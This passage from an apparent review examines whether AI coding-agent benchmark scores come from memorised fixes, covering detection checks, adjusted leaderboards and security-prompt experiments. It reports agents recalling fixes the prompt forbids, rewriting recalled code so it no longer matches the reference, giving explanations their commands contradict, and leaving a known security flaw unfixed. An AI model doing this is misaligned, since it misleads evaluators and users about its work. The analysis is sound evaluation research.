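On the three open models, BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9, far higher than that of the likelihood methods. However, the test favours BenchChecker because the correct answers depended on what was in the training data, which BenchChecker infers from the project's public history. BenchChecker shows that a model probably had the chance to learn a fix, but not whether the model remembered or used it.

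#### How much scores fall

Wu, He and colleagues applied BenchChecker to leaderboard results on two benchmarks of ordinary bug repair. On SWE-bench Verified, the top entry solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 tasks that BenchChecker classified as clean (74.7%). The solve rates of the other top-ten entries fell somewhat more, by up to 11.8% of their original value. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, these relative drops ranged from 9.9% to 55.9%. The largest was for an entry using Llama 4, which solved 20 of all 128 tasks but only 4 of the 58 clean ones.

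The losses were greater on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified bugs that would take a person one to four hours to fix, each of the top ten entries lost at least 20% of its original rate. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs become harder.

This conclusion rests on a small number of tasks. The top entry solved 10 of the 17 contaminated tasks in this group and 9 of the 25 clean ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other entries show the same pattern, but all ten attempted the same 42 tasks and seven used models from the Claude 4 family, so their results are far from independent.

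The clean tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Most of these fixes predated the models' training cutoffs, so a task usually counted as clean because the developers had since removed or rewritten the repaired code. Code that developers keep rewriting may be harder to repair.

The effect has shrunk over time. The best entry using a 2023 model lost 42.5% of its rate on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 5.2% for the best entry in 2025. Later models had at least as much opportunity to see the fixes, so exposure alone doesn't determine how much a score depends on memory.

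### Agents that mention a known vulnerability

Agents sometimes state what they remember in their transcripts. RustMizan checked a small number of transcripts with Docent, a tool for searching and summarising them. Docent flagged one in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was examining code from smallvec, a Rust library. The model gave the vulnerability's CVE number (CVE-2018-20991), its security advisory number and the affected version, and suggested which lines were at fault. None of this was in the instructions.

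A CVE number in a model's answer is more direct evidence of memorisation than a change in score, because the model can't work out the number by reading code. It can invent one, though, so someone has to check that the number matches the vulnerability. The instructions may also have encouraged the model to mention what it remembered, since the answer form had a field for its "thought process, recall, and explanation".

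Searching a model's output for mentions of a known vulnerability gives at best a lower limit on recall. A model may remember a vulnerability without mentioning it, and its written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A model may also name a CVE and then find the flaw by analysing the code. Evaluators therefore have to examine each solution individually to judge whether it came from memory.

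### Are the tasks too complex to memorise?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in SecureVibeBench may be in models' training data, but they argue that memory would hardly help because an agent has to edit several files in a large project, working from a newly written description it cannot have seen. They also cite the security benchmarks CyberGym and SEC-bench, which found no statistically significant difference between tasks from before and after the training cutoff.

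A project's size is a poor measure of how much an agent would have to remember. SecureVibeBench projects average about 555,000 lines of code, but the developers' solutions average 42.5 lines in about two files. The new description doesn't hide the project, since the agent can still see the surrounding code, and that may be enough for it to recall the missing part.

Even the smallest LSCBench tasks require more than three times as much code on average. Yet when security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Exact recall therefore still happens on complex tasks, though it may be less common.

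The results from CyberGym and SEC-bench are also hard to apply to SecureVibeBench. In both benchmarks, agents reproduce or repair a vulnerability already in the code, so remembering it should help. In SecureVibeBench, an agent may instead remember the change that introduced the flaw, which would lower its score.

### Do low scores rule out memorisation?

Majdoub and colleagues argue in their study of bug repair that if their models had memorised the solutions to Defects4J, the repair rate would have been nearly perfect. The highest rate was 32.5%, so they conclude that the models had to reason.

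This argument rules out only the possibility that a model memorised all the solutions and could always use them. A model might remember a fifth of the fixes and solve some of the other bugs by reasoning. Its score would be low, but much of it would come from memory.

A model can also fail on a task whose solution it has seen. BenchChecker found 30 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the top ten entries consistently failed. In 16 of them, the models failed mainly because they looked for the bug in the wrong place, and in another eight because they repaired only part of it.

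Majdoub and colleagues also claim that their system, which adjusts the number of agents to the difficulty of the bug, consistently did better than versions with a fixed design. They consider this unlikely if memory explained the results. But when they sorted the bugs into eight groups by benchmark and difficulty, a fixed version had a higher repair rate in three of them, including one of the three Defects4J groups. Even a consistent advantage wouldn't show how many of the repairs came from memory, because a better design might also help a model apply a fix it remembers.

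### When memory makes code less secure

The argument from low scores is even weaker for secure code generation. In bug repair, the remembered answer is usually correct, but a model tested on a benchmark built from vulnerability fixes may have seen both the vulnerable and the fixed code, and may reproduce either. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at LSCBench show that memory can cause failures.

Suppose a model writes secure, working code on 25% of tasks when it does not recall memorised code. On 40 tasks out of 100, it recalls the old vulnerable code, which works but fails the security tests, so its joint pass rate falls to 15%. If it also recalls the fixed version on 13 other tasks, the rate returns to about 25%, even though more than half of its solutions now come from memory.

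Nobody has measured these proportions for a real model. The LSCBench review covered only failures, so the proportions can't be calculated from it. Recall can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake, since a model may write the same insecure code as the original developers just because it is the obvious way to do the job.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower joint pass rate on LSCBench's function tasks than on its repository tasks, which is consistent with memorisation hurting its score. But the code around a missing function could also lead a model towards the old design, even if the model hadn't memorised it.

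Comparing scores by task date can miss memorisation in secure code generation. If a model reproduces memorised vulnerable code about as often as memorised fixes, its scores on old and new tasks may be similar even though it relies heavily on memorisation for the old ones. A lower score on old tasks wouldn't rule out memorisation either, since the model may be reproducing memorised code from before the fix.

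## How do evaluators tell a model's own reasoning from a remembered fix?

A passing test doesn't show whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it. Comparing the model's results on old and new tasks, or changing the code in the tasks, can suggest how much it relies on memory overall. But to correct a score, an evaluator has to judge each solution separately, and a remembered fix can look exactly like one the agent worked out. Endor Labs makes this judgement for entries in the Agent Security League and has published its procedure in some detail.

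### Four checks and an adjudicator

Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, describes four automatic checks that run on every solution:

1. A search of the trajectory for commands that look up the fix in the project's history, on the web or in an installed copy.
2. A comparison with the reference patch. This raises a flag if the similarity is at least 0.90, or if the solution contains at least 0.70 of the security part of the patch.
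3. A search for signs of recall, such as lines, text strings or comments that match the fix word for word, CVE numbers in the code, and remarks in the trajectory which suggest that the agent remembered the fix.
4. A check for passes on overly strict tests, which demand details that an agent could hardly guess.

The separate threshold for the security part is useful because the developers' fix makes up only about a sixth of the average reference patch. A solution can contain the whole fix and still differ from the reference patch overall.

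If a solution gets even one flag, a language model adjudicates it using the task description, the trajectory and both patches. The model goes through the trajectory step by step and assesses how complex the fix is, whether the solution repeats the original's wording, and whether the agent could have derived the suspicious parts from the project. It then outputs a verdict on whether the solution counts as cheating, along with how the fix reached the agent and a confidence level. Endor Labs removes credit only in confirmed cases.

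The adjudicator's judgement matters much more for memorisation than for environment leakage. With leakage, the record includes the command that displayed the fix. In April, Compagna applied an earlier version of the procedure to three entries on the SusVibes leaderboard, whose agents had mostly copied fixes from project history, and the adjudicator confirmed 334 of 354 flagged solutions (94%). Memorisation leaves no such command, so the adjudicator has to estimate what the agent could have worked out.

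### Flagged solutions that the adjudicator cleared

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had seven flagged solutions in July, and the adjudicator cleared all of them. Four had passed the security tests. (One sentence in the post says five of eight, but its table lists these seven.)

| Task | Reason for the flag | Passed security tests | Confidence in the clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-rest-registration | Identical patch, signs of recall | Yes | High |
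| FastAPI | Signs of recall | Yes | Medium |
| Django, URL matching | Signs of recall | Yes | High |
| Django, `verify_password()` | Signs of recall | Yes | Medium |
| authentik | Signs of recall | No | High |
| Flask | 0.75 of the security part | No | High |
| Django, CVE-2019-14234 | 0.70 of the security part | No | High |

The solution for django-rest-registration, a library that handles user accounts, matches the reference patch character for character. It consists of two lines:

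```python
self._salt = self._calculate_salt(data)
self._signer = Signer(salt=self._salt)
```

The adjudicator found that the task left only one way to write the two matching lines. The agent was asked to set up `_salt` and `_signer`. The method that calculates the salt is already in the file, another method uses `self._signer`, and Django's `Signer` takes an argument called `salt`. An agent that had never seen the fix would have to write the same two lines, so the match is not evidence for or against memorization.

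Compagna also notes that the agent first reproduced the error and wrote its own test for tampered data, which he thinks a memorised answer would not produce. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has memorised two lines of code can still test them. The constraints that are evidence against copying also limit what the agent's success shows, because the file and the request already contained most of the design.

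The FastAPI case is less clear-cut. FastAPI is a framework for web services, and the fix makes it check a request's declared content type before reading the body as JSON, a common data format. Eleven of the fix's 15 security lines also appear in the agent's solution. The adjudicator judged that a programmer could have derived them, because they use Python's standard tool for content types, a marker value found elsewhere in the project, and a well-known test for JSON types. The agent's solution also differs from the reference patch in some ways. For example, it reads the body as JSON when a request declares no content type, which the reference patch doesn't do. Compagna treats such differences as independent design decisions.

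In Django's `verify_password()`, the agent's version matches the original on five of the seven security lines. Both run a dummy password comparison, and there are few other ways to prevent the timing attack. However, the original comment refers to an old issue, #20760, while the agent's comment explains the delay in different words and gives no issue number.

In the other Django task, the vulnerable code marks the end of a URL pattern with `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a URL ending in a line break could pass a check that should reject it. Both the agent and the original developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. But the developers' version goes through the pattern with a `while` loop that shortens it at each step, whereas the agent's uses Python's `finditer` and tracks its position in a variable called `previous_end`. The overall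 similarity between the two fixes is 0.57. The agent also worked through six failing tests, all about the wording of an error message, and Compagna calls this "debugging, not recall".

These comparisons use only the code from the original fix, and a model may have trained on later versions of the same project. Soon after the fix, in version 0.65.3, FastAPI went back to reading a body with no declared content type as JSON, and kept that default until early 2026. Recent versions of Django also use `finditer` and a variable named `previous_end` in this function. The agent may have arrived at both designs independently, but a difference from the reference patch is not good evidence that it did.

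The count of confirmed cases rose from zero to one in September, when Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, listed a case for GPT-5.6 Sol without naming the task. The model's functional pass rate had fallen from 70.9% to 67.6% and its joint pass rate from 23.5% to 20.1%, a loss of six solutions on each measure across the League's 179 scored tasks. The confirmed case can explain only one of the six, and Compagna does not account for the other five.

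### Confirmed recall

A task from Plone, a system for managing websites, produced much stronger evidence of recall. The missing code determines which kinds of uploaded file a browser may display and which it must download. Compagna reports that the agent's solution reproduced the imports, the lists of allowed and forbidden types, and the comments from the developers' fix, including one saying that some types "must always be downloaded, for security reasons". None of this was in the task description. The adjudicator classified the solution as recall with high confidence.

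Matching comments are good evidence that a model remembered a fix, because comments don't affect what a program does. Two programmers who solve the same problem may write the same line of code, but they have no reason to explain it in the same words. Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences, and some of the matching comments in Compagna's review are hundreds of characters long.

Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, gives further examples from that model's first run in Claude Code, where recall accounted for 33 of 38 confirmed cases:

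- In NumPy, a library for numerical work, the model read one file and then wrote 34 lines identical to the reference patch, including an offhand remark about legacy behaviour.
- In python-rsa, a cryptography library, a comment cited CVE-2020-13757, a number that appears nowhere in the task or the project.
- In httplib2, which sends web requests, the model recreated a method of about 290 lines at 97% similarity after little exploration, with comments that cite two CWEs.
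- In Jinja, the solution included the original notes on which version of the library had changed the function.

Compagna reports that when the same model ran in Cursor, one solution repeated a typo from the reference patch. The model could not have derived that typo from the surrounding code.

Two of Claude Fable 5's secure solutions were hard to classify. One limits the size of compressed data in jwcrypto, a library for encrypted messages, so that a small message can't expand until it exhausts the computer's memory. The other stops lxml, which processes web pages, from accepting images that can contain scripts. Both were close to the developers' fixes, and Compagna concedes that he can't completely rule out memorisation. He accepted them because they differed from the developers' fixes in small ways, such as how they insert values into text, and because the model appeared to derive each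 fix in its reasoning. For jwcrypto, it copied the style of an existing limit in the project and considered how far compressed data can expand.

The agent therefore gets the benefit of the doubt. That is reasonable for a rule about cheating, where a false accusation is worse than a missed case, but less suitable for estimating how often a model reasons its way to a secure solution, because every doubtful case counts as a success.

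### Overly strict tests as detectors

Endor Labs excludes the 21 tasks with overly strict tests from the scores, but treats a pass on one of them as a possible sign that the model remembered the fix.

How much a pass proves depends on how often the model recalls fixes in general. Let *q* be the share of tasks on which it recalls the fix, *r* the chance that it passes a strict test when it does, and *h* the chance that it passes honestly. Then:

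$$\Pr(\text{recall} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,h}$$

Suppose a model passes 80% of the tasks where it recalls the fix (*r*) and 2% of the tasks where it doesn't (*h*). If it recalls the fix on 10% of tasks, there is an 82% chance that a given pass came from recall. If it recalls the fix on only 1% of tasks, the chance falls to 29%, and the model more likely passed without recall. Nobody knows the real values, so a pass is grounds for inspection rather than proof of recall.

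An agent can also pass honestly if it can see the exact wording somewhere. In SusVibes, the functional tests are visible, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the expected error message in them during the Django URL task. The adjudicator therefore has to check whether the project already contained the text.

In Claude Fable 5's first run, 5 of the 21 strict tasks (24%) were recall cases, compared with 28 of the other 179 (16%). We would expect a larger gap if strict tests caught much recall that the other checks missed, but five cases are too few to tell. So far, the strict tests' main contribution has come from a single task.

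### Recall followed by changes

One task in the evaluation of Claude Opus 5 came from aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, and its test requires a very specific error message. In *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, Compagna explains that this task exposed a gap in the procedure. The similarity checks compared only the final patch with the reference patch, so an agent could first write remembered code and then change it enough that the two no longer looked alike. Compagna calls this pattern "recall-then-diverge".

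Endor Labs now examines the whole sequence of an agent's edits. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the evaluators measure how much of the security fix appears in the first edit, how much appears at the peak, and how suddenly it appears. They also check whether the agent wrote a distinctive string before it could have seen that string in the project.

Suppose a fix has ten security-related lines. Agent A's first draft contains nine of them, and later edits reduce the number to four. Agent B's drafts contain two, then three, then four. Both final patches contain four of the lines, but only agent A's drafts suggest that it remembered the fix.

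A fix that appears suddenly could be remembered or reasoned out, because many agents plan before they write. On the Vyper task, Claude Fable 5.1 spent about 90 turns reading before it wrote any code, and code prepared that way will appear all at once. The timing of a distinctive string is better evidence. If an agent reproduces an unusual error message exactly before opening any file that contains it, memory is the obvious explanation.

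The sequence of edits also doesn't show why an agent changed remembered code. The agent may have changed it because it came from a different version of the project and failed a test, or because the prompt forbids recovering an existing fix and warns of an automatic check. The pattern shows that the agent started from the known fix, but not that it meant to hide this.

Under the new check, Claude Opus 5 lost credit for four secure solutions that no other agent had achieved, but kept credit for nine others. Compagna also rechecked competing runs. The joint pass rate of Claude Fable 5 in Cursor fell from 29.1% in July to 25.7% after the recheck, or by about six solutions.

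Of the 17 confirmed cases for Claude Fable 5.1, 16 were recall. In 12 of the 17, according to Compagna, the model remembered the structure of the fix but implemented it differently. These 12 are the most debatable of the confirmed cases, since much of the final code may be the model's own work. An engineer who half remembers another project's solution and then writes a different one would not normally be accused of copying.

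### Scores with and without recalled solutions

Since September, Endor Labs has reported scores in two forms. "Memorisation kept" gives credit for confirmed recall, and "memorisation removed" counts it as failure. The leaderboard uses the second form. Compagna gives these results for three models in Claude Code:

| Model | Confirmed cases | Functional, kept | Functional, removed | Joint, kept | Joint, removed |
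|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Claude Opus 5 has more secure solutions than Claude Fable 5.1 when recalled solutions are counted (83 to 74), but fewer when they are removed (58 to 67). Removing them also puts Opus 5 behind GPT-6 Astra, which had a joint pass rate of 34.1% in Codex and no confirmed cases of recall.

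The recalled solutions were secure more often than the rest. Across the three models, Endor Labs removed 75 working solutions, of which 54 (72%) were secure. Of the 396 working solutions that remained, 160 (40%) were secure. Recall therefore raised the security scores by a larger proportion than the functional scores. Part of this difference comes from the method, since the checks look for solutions that resemble a secure patch.

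Neither form of the score measures how the model would do without its memory. Removing recalled solutions assumes the model would have failed all of those tasks without memory, while keeping them assumes it would have done just as well. If the procedure found every recalled solution and memory never made a result worse, the rate without memory would be between 37.4% and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and between 32.4% and 46.4% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's range contains Fable 5.1's, so these results don't settle which model is better at writing secure code it hasn't seen.

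The two models are almost equal on the honest-attempt score, which also leaves confirmed cases out of the denominator. The published figures imply a score between 40% and 41% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, depending on how many confirmed cases were on scored tasks. Haynes also calculates that 42.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's remaining working solutions are secure, compared with 43.9% of Claude Opus 5's.

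#### Claude Fable 5.2

The choice of measure matters even more for Claude Fable 5.2, which Endor Labs tested in Claude Code in November. It had a functional pass rate of 64.8% and a joint pass rate of 36.9%, after the removal of 63 solutions for recall. Endor Labs concludes that the model is faster and cheaper than Claude Fable 5.1 but not more secure, since their joint pass rates are now equal. (Later posts give 36.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 instead of 37.4%, a difference of one solution.)

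That conclusion depends on counting 63 solutions as failures. At most 21 of them were on tasks that the League leaves out of its scores, so between 42 and 63 were on scored tasks. That leaves between 116 and 137 scored tasks, on which Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 66 secure solutions. Its honest-attempt score is therefore between 48% and 57%, well above the 40% to 41% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The newer model may therefore write secure code more often when it doesn't recall the fix, or the remaining tasks may be easier than average. A third possibility is that a model with so much visible recall also has more recall that the checks miss. The median time per task fell from 7.2 minutes to 1.9, which could equally mean that the model is writing down what it remembers or that it runs faster.

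#### Differences between developers and harnesses

OpenAI's models have had fewer confirmed cases than Anthropic's. The adjudicator cleared all 16 of GPT-6 Astra's flagged solutions. Compagna credits part of this result to Codex, which blocks the usual forms of environment leakage by restricting the commands an agent can run. But that restriction can't prevent recall, and the difference between the two companies' models also appears when they use the same harness. In Compagna's June results for Cursor, GPT-5.5 had seven confirmed cases of all kinds and Claude Opus 4.8 had 23.

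Not every Claude model recalls fixes often. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* (Compagna, 2026) reports only eight confirmed cases for that model, six from fixed copies in the workspace and two from recall. The same model had 17 confirmed cases in Cursor. Claude Fable 5 had 33 recall cases in Claude Code and 28 in Cursor, although its memory was presumably the same in both. A count of confirmed recall cases measures how often recall was evident during one run, not how many fixes the model has memorized.

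### Should recall count against a model?

Engineers also rely on what they have seen before. A developer who knows how Django prevents timing attacks will use that knowledge in the next project. Compagna accepts that using remembered knowledge is not inherently wrong in ordinary software work, but says the League has the narrower purpose of measuring whether an agent can reason from the code in front of it. The prompt states that solutions must be based on the agent's own reasoning and prohibits any method of recovering an existing fix.

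The reply justifies leaving recalled solutions out of a measure of reasoning, but not calling them cheating in the same sense as looking up the fix. An agent can decide not to run a command, but a model may have no way to tell a remembered fix from its general knowledge of programming. Compagna himself writes that no instruction can prevent recall, though in another post from the same day he suggests that it might be worth adding clearer guidance about recall to the prompt.

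A remembered fix is also hard to distinguish from a remembered principle. Every model that avoids SQL injection learned about it from other people's code. The procedure treats a fix as remembered if it contains details that an agent could not derive from the project, such as comments, CVE numbers and typing errors. This works for verbatim copies, but a model that remembers only which check a function needs has most of the advantage of having seen the fix and leaves almost no trace of it.

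Which score is more useful depends on the code someone plans to write. These solutions are for public projects with published fixes. A company's own new software has no published fix to remember, so a score that includes recall overstates how well an agent will do on it. For someone who wants an agent to rebuild a well-known public component, recall is useful, and there's little reason to subtract it from the score.

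### How reliable are the verdicts?

Endor Labs publishes no error rate for its adjudicator. Calculating one would be hard because it requires a set of solutions for which someone knows whether the model remembered the fix, and nobody knows that for commercial models. RustMizan created such a set by training small models on the test itself, but used it to test a different detection method.

The later corrections all added cases of recall that earlier checks had missed, so the current counts may also be too low. The evaluators had counted the four Claude Opus 5 solutions, and several by Claude Fable 5 in Cursor, as genuine until they looked at the order of the edits. GPT-5.6 Sol went from no confirmed cases to one. The corrections don't show how often the adjudicator wrongly confirms a case, because the rechecks were designed to find more recall.

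The most obvious gap is paraphrased recall, where a model restates a remembered fix in different words. The edit history helps if the model writes down the remembered code before changing it. If it paraphrases from the start, no early version will match the known fix. The automatic checks would then probably not flag the solution, so the adjudicator would never see it.

The checks also mainly detect recall of the secure version. A model that reproduces the old vulnerable code from memory will fail the security tests, but Endor Labs removes only successes due to memory from the score. The adjusted joint pass rate may therefore be too low for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reproduced the vulnerable code from memory on LSCBench.

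#### The agent's own account

An agent's explanation of its work can't establish whether it reasoned out a fix or remembered it either. In the Mako task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the installed copy it had found "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". Compagna searched the trajectory for that earlier reasoning and found no draft or hypothesis.

In that case, the commands contradicted the explanation. Recall often leaves no such evidence, because a model can remember a fix without running a command. It could then write a plausible derivation of the fix, and the trajectory would look like careful reasoning. This weakens the decision to clear the jwcrypto solution, which rested partly on the model's reasoning about compression. It matters less for django-rest-registration, where the adjudicator could trace each part of the solution to something in the project or the request.

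### "No recall found" and "reasoning shown"

According to Compagna, a result with no confirmed cheating can mean either that the checks missed something or that they found independent reasoning. After manual inspection, he concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol's July result was of the second kind. But the inspection he describes covers only the seven flagged solutions, not the other 193.

At that time the model had 42 secure solutions on the scored tasks, and the checks had flagged only four of them. The other 38 counted because nothing about them looked suspicious, which doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to them. Paradoxically, the best-documented evidence of independent work is for the solutions that most resembled the developers' fix.

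Endor Labs also examines solutions that only one agent has achieved. One of Claude Fable 5.1's unique solutions is for html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The vulnerable version cleaned the text before converting unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script tag in full-width characters, which passed the cleaning step as harmless text and then became a working tag. The fix converts the characters before cleaning the text.

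The benchmark had deleted the whole method, about 300 lines. Compagna reports that the agent rebuilt it piece by piece, running 34 functional tests as it went, and that the trajectory contains no mention of a CVE or hidden test. The agent's version had a similarity of only 0.09 to the reference patch and stripped out control characters, a defence that the original fix lacks. The model might still have remembered that the conversion should come first. But the gradual work and the extra defence are positive evidence that it did more than repeat a fix, and a clean result from the automatic checks provides no comparable evidence.

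## Does a secure result show that the model recognised the risk?

An agent can write original code that passes the security tests without ever considering an attack. On LSCBench, Qwen3.8-Max solved the libheif task with a loop that follows references from one image to the next and stops when there are none. The vulnerable code lacked that check. Wu and colleagues found no discussion of malformed images in the model's trajectory and think the check is there because people normally write such loops that way. In another LSCBench success, Claude Fable 5 rewrote the `mount` service to pass the arguments as a list and explained in a comment that it did this "so stored fields cannot inject commands". The comment is better evidence of recognition than the test result, which is the same in both cases, but it is not proof, since a model can learn a comment along with the code.

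### Knowing, noticing and implementing

To write secure code deliberately, a model has to know a defence, notice that the code needs it, and implement it without breaking the feature. The joint pass rate merges these abilities. Leaving aside code that is secure by habit or luck, it is roughly

$$\text{joint pass rate} \approx k \times n \times i$$

where *k* is the share of tasks for which the model knows a defence, *n* is how often it then notices the need, and *i* is how often it then implements the defence properly. Suppose one model has values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and another has 0.4, 0.8 and 0.75. Both score 24%. A reminder that doubled the first model's noticing would raise its score to 49%, but the second model would reach only 30% even if it noticed every risk.

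Models seem to know most of the defences. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,382 questions about 456 published rules for secure coding and tested four systems on them. The rules came in three sets, and the lowest average score on any set was 86.2%. But one of the four systems, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, had joint pass rates of only 60.5% on CWEval and 34.2% on BaxBench. The size of this gap means little, because answering a question is easier than writing a program. The questions also name the rule, so the model doesn't have to notice that the rule applies.

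Models can often find the flaws in their own code as well. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models for a security review of 89 programs they had written, in which an automated prover had confirmed vulnerabilities. The models flagged 70 as vulnerable. Since all 89 were vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Asking for a review also tells the model to look for security flaws, as the TOSSS prompts do when they ask for the more secure version.

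Other failures come from the implementation. Patir and colleagues asked models to criticise and rewrite their own code. In one task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the required type of encryption with a stronger one, and the program could no longer decrypt the data it was supposed to. In another experiment, a version of Qwen2.5 trained for security had to stop attackers from inserting line breaks to add extra headers to a web response. The model checked that the text was valid UTF-8, a standard text encoding, but line breaks are valid UTF-8. It evidently recognised that the text needed a check but chose the wrong one.

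Giving an agent increasingly detailed hints can help show why it writes insecure code. *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of whether coding agents learn from their security failures, uses six levels of guidance, from a one-line reminder to a description of what the reference fix does. An agent that succeeds with only the reminder must already have known the defence. If it still fails when given the description of the fix, it has trouble implementing the defence.

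### What happens when the prompt mentions security

Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 LSCBench tasks with one sentence added to the prompt, asking for code that meets the functional requirements and is secure. Patir and colleagues tried general security advice on two benchmarks. Vero and colleagues compared general advice on BaxBench with an "oracle" prompt that names every weakness the tests check for and explains how to avoid it. On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues had the agent choose the relevant CWEs from a list before it started coding, and in a separate run gave it the correct ones.

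| Benchmark and model | Addition to the prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | One sentence | 89.1 → 87.6% | 24.7 → 46.2% | 28 → 53% |
| LSCBench, GLM-5.3 | One sentence | 87.1 → 87.6% | 21.3 → 38.2% | 24 → 44% |
| LSCBench, Qwen3.8-Max | One sentence | 89.3 → 91.8% | 22.0 → 37.6% | 25 → 41% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One sentence | 73.6 → 70.4% | 18.0 → 19.1% | 24 → 27% |
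| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | General advice | 84.9 → 82.4% | 60.5 → 72.3% | 71 → 88% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | General advice | 52.6 → 53.8% | 34.2 → 38.3% | 65 → 71% |
| BaxBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General advice | 53.6 → 45.5% | 32.9 → 34.5% | 61 → 76% |
| BaxBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Every tested weakness | 53.6 → 41.0% | 32.9 → 35.4% | 61 → 86% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | CWEs the agent chose | 57.0 → 50.0% | 11.8 → 14.5% | 21 → 29% |
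| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | The correct CWEs | 57.0 → 55.4% | 11.8 → 15.1% | 21 → 27% |

The secure share of working code rose in every case, but the joint pass rate rose much less where the model lost working solutions. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the agent wrote 22 working, secure solutions without CWEs, 27 when it chose the CWEs itself and 28 when it was given the correct ones. This is a small improvement, although they say in their abstract that hints about the vulnerability cannot mitigate the problem. The baseline already included a general reminder, so these results show only what the CWEs added.

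An increase in the share of working applications that are secure can also be misleading. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a test on BaxBench in which the model received detailed security requirements. No attack succeeded against 86% of the working applications, compared with 65% without the requirements. But the number of applications that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. With the requirements, more applications also refused the inputs that the attacks needed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those applications were secure.

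#### Why the gains differ

The effect varies greatly between models. The same sentence on the same LSCBench tasks added 21.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The smaller gain amounts to five tasks and could easily be chance. Vero and colleagues likewise found that three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained considerably from general advice, while the other models they tested did not.

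The gain from advice also depends on the task. With the same advice, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini gained about 12 points on CWEval's short functions and four on BaxBench's whole applications. A model can break an application in more ways than it can break a single function.

Better information in the prompt doesn't necessarily help. On BaxBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint pass rate was only 0.9 points higher when the prompt named every tested weakness than when it gave general advice, and the functional pass rate fell by another 4.5 points. The request for both function and security in the LSCBench sentence may have helped the models keep both, but none of these experiments tested that wording separately.

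The SusVibes results may also be out of date. Zhao and colleagues tested the CWE hints only on Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. Compagna has since measured a functional pass rate of 82.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code on the League's version of the tasks. With a model that strong, adding security instructions might reduce the functional pass rate less.

#### What the gains say about recognition

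GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 97 more working, secure solutions with the reminder than without it. It must have been able to implement a defence on most of these tasks already, so without the reminder it failed to attend to the risk. This is the clearest evidence that models often fail to apply security knowledge they have.

The tasks that stayed insecure are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues take them as a sign that the models still lack knowledge of secure coding. But a general reminder doesn't specify where the danger is, so a model may be able to write the right defence and still put it in the wrong place.

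The SusVibes experiment provides some evidence for this. The agent chose about seven of the 79 CWEs per task, so random choices would have included the correct one about 9% of the time. In the working but insecure solutions, it had identified 56% of the correct CWEs, so it often named the right kind of weakness and still wrote vulnerable code. The figure for secure solutions was 67%, but there were only 27 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

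Agents can also notice a security problem and decide to leave it. In the failed attempts that security experts reviewed for Wu and colleagues, Kimi K3's own tests sometimes revealed a problem, but the model decided not to fix it because "the test is too strict".

### The same vulnerability at three sizes

LSCBench's three task sizes also test whether a model recognises a risk. A model that understands that a stored path could contain a command should guard against this however much of the service it has to write. Claude Fable 5 had a joint pass rate of 25.1%, but it secured only 18 scenarios (12%) at all three sizes. Wu and colleagues conclude that securing one version is no evidence that a model has fully understood the vulnerability.

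The stricter figure would be lower than the ordinary one even for a model that understood the risk well. Each model attempted each task only once, and a model with an 80% chance of securing each version would secure all three 51% of the time. The versions also differ in difficulty, and a model that fails only the hardest one still fails the scenario. Some of these failures are unrelated to security, since Claude Fable 5 produced working code at all three sizes for only 124 scenarios.

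Claude Fable 5's joint pass rates for function, file and repository tasks make it possible to judge how consistent it was. If its results at the three sizes were unrelated, it would secure all three versions of

$$0.220 \times 0.267 \times 0.267 \approx 1.6\%$$

of the scenarios, or about two. If it were perfectly consistent, it would secure 22%, or 33 scenarios. The actual figure of 18 is about halfway between. Of the 33 scenarios in which it secured the function version, it secured both other versions in 55%. Across all 150 scenarios, it did so in at most 25%. Success at one size is therefore fairly good evidence of success at the others, which weakens Wu and colleagues' conclusion.

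Kimi K3 was much less consistent. It secured all three versions of three scenarios, compared with the 18 it would have secured if it had been perfectly consistent. Its successes may have depended more on the details of each task, although three scenarios are a small basis for comparison.

Consistent results don't prove that the model recognised the risk, however. A model that always passes command arguments as a list, because it learned to write them that way, would write secure code for every version of the `mount` task without considering an attacker. Some scenarios are also easier than others for models of every size, which makes results look consistent whatever the reason for success.

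### Does more work produce more secure code?

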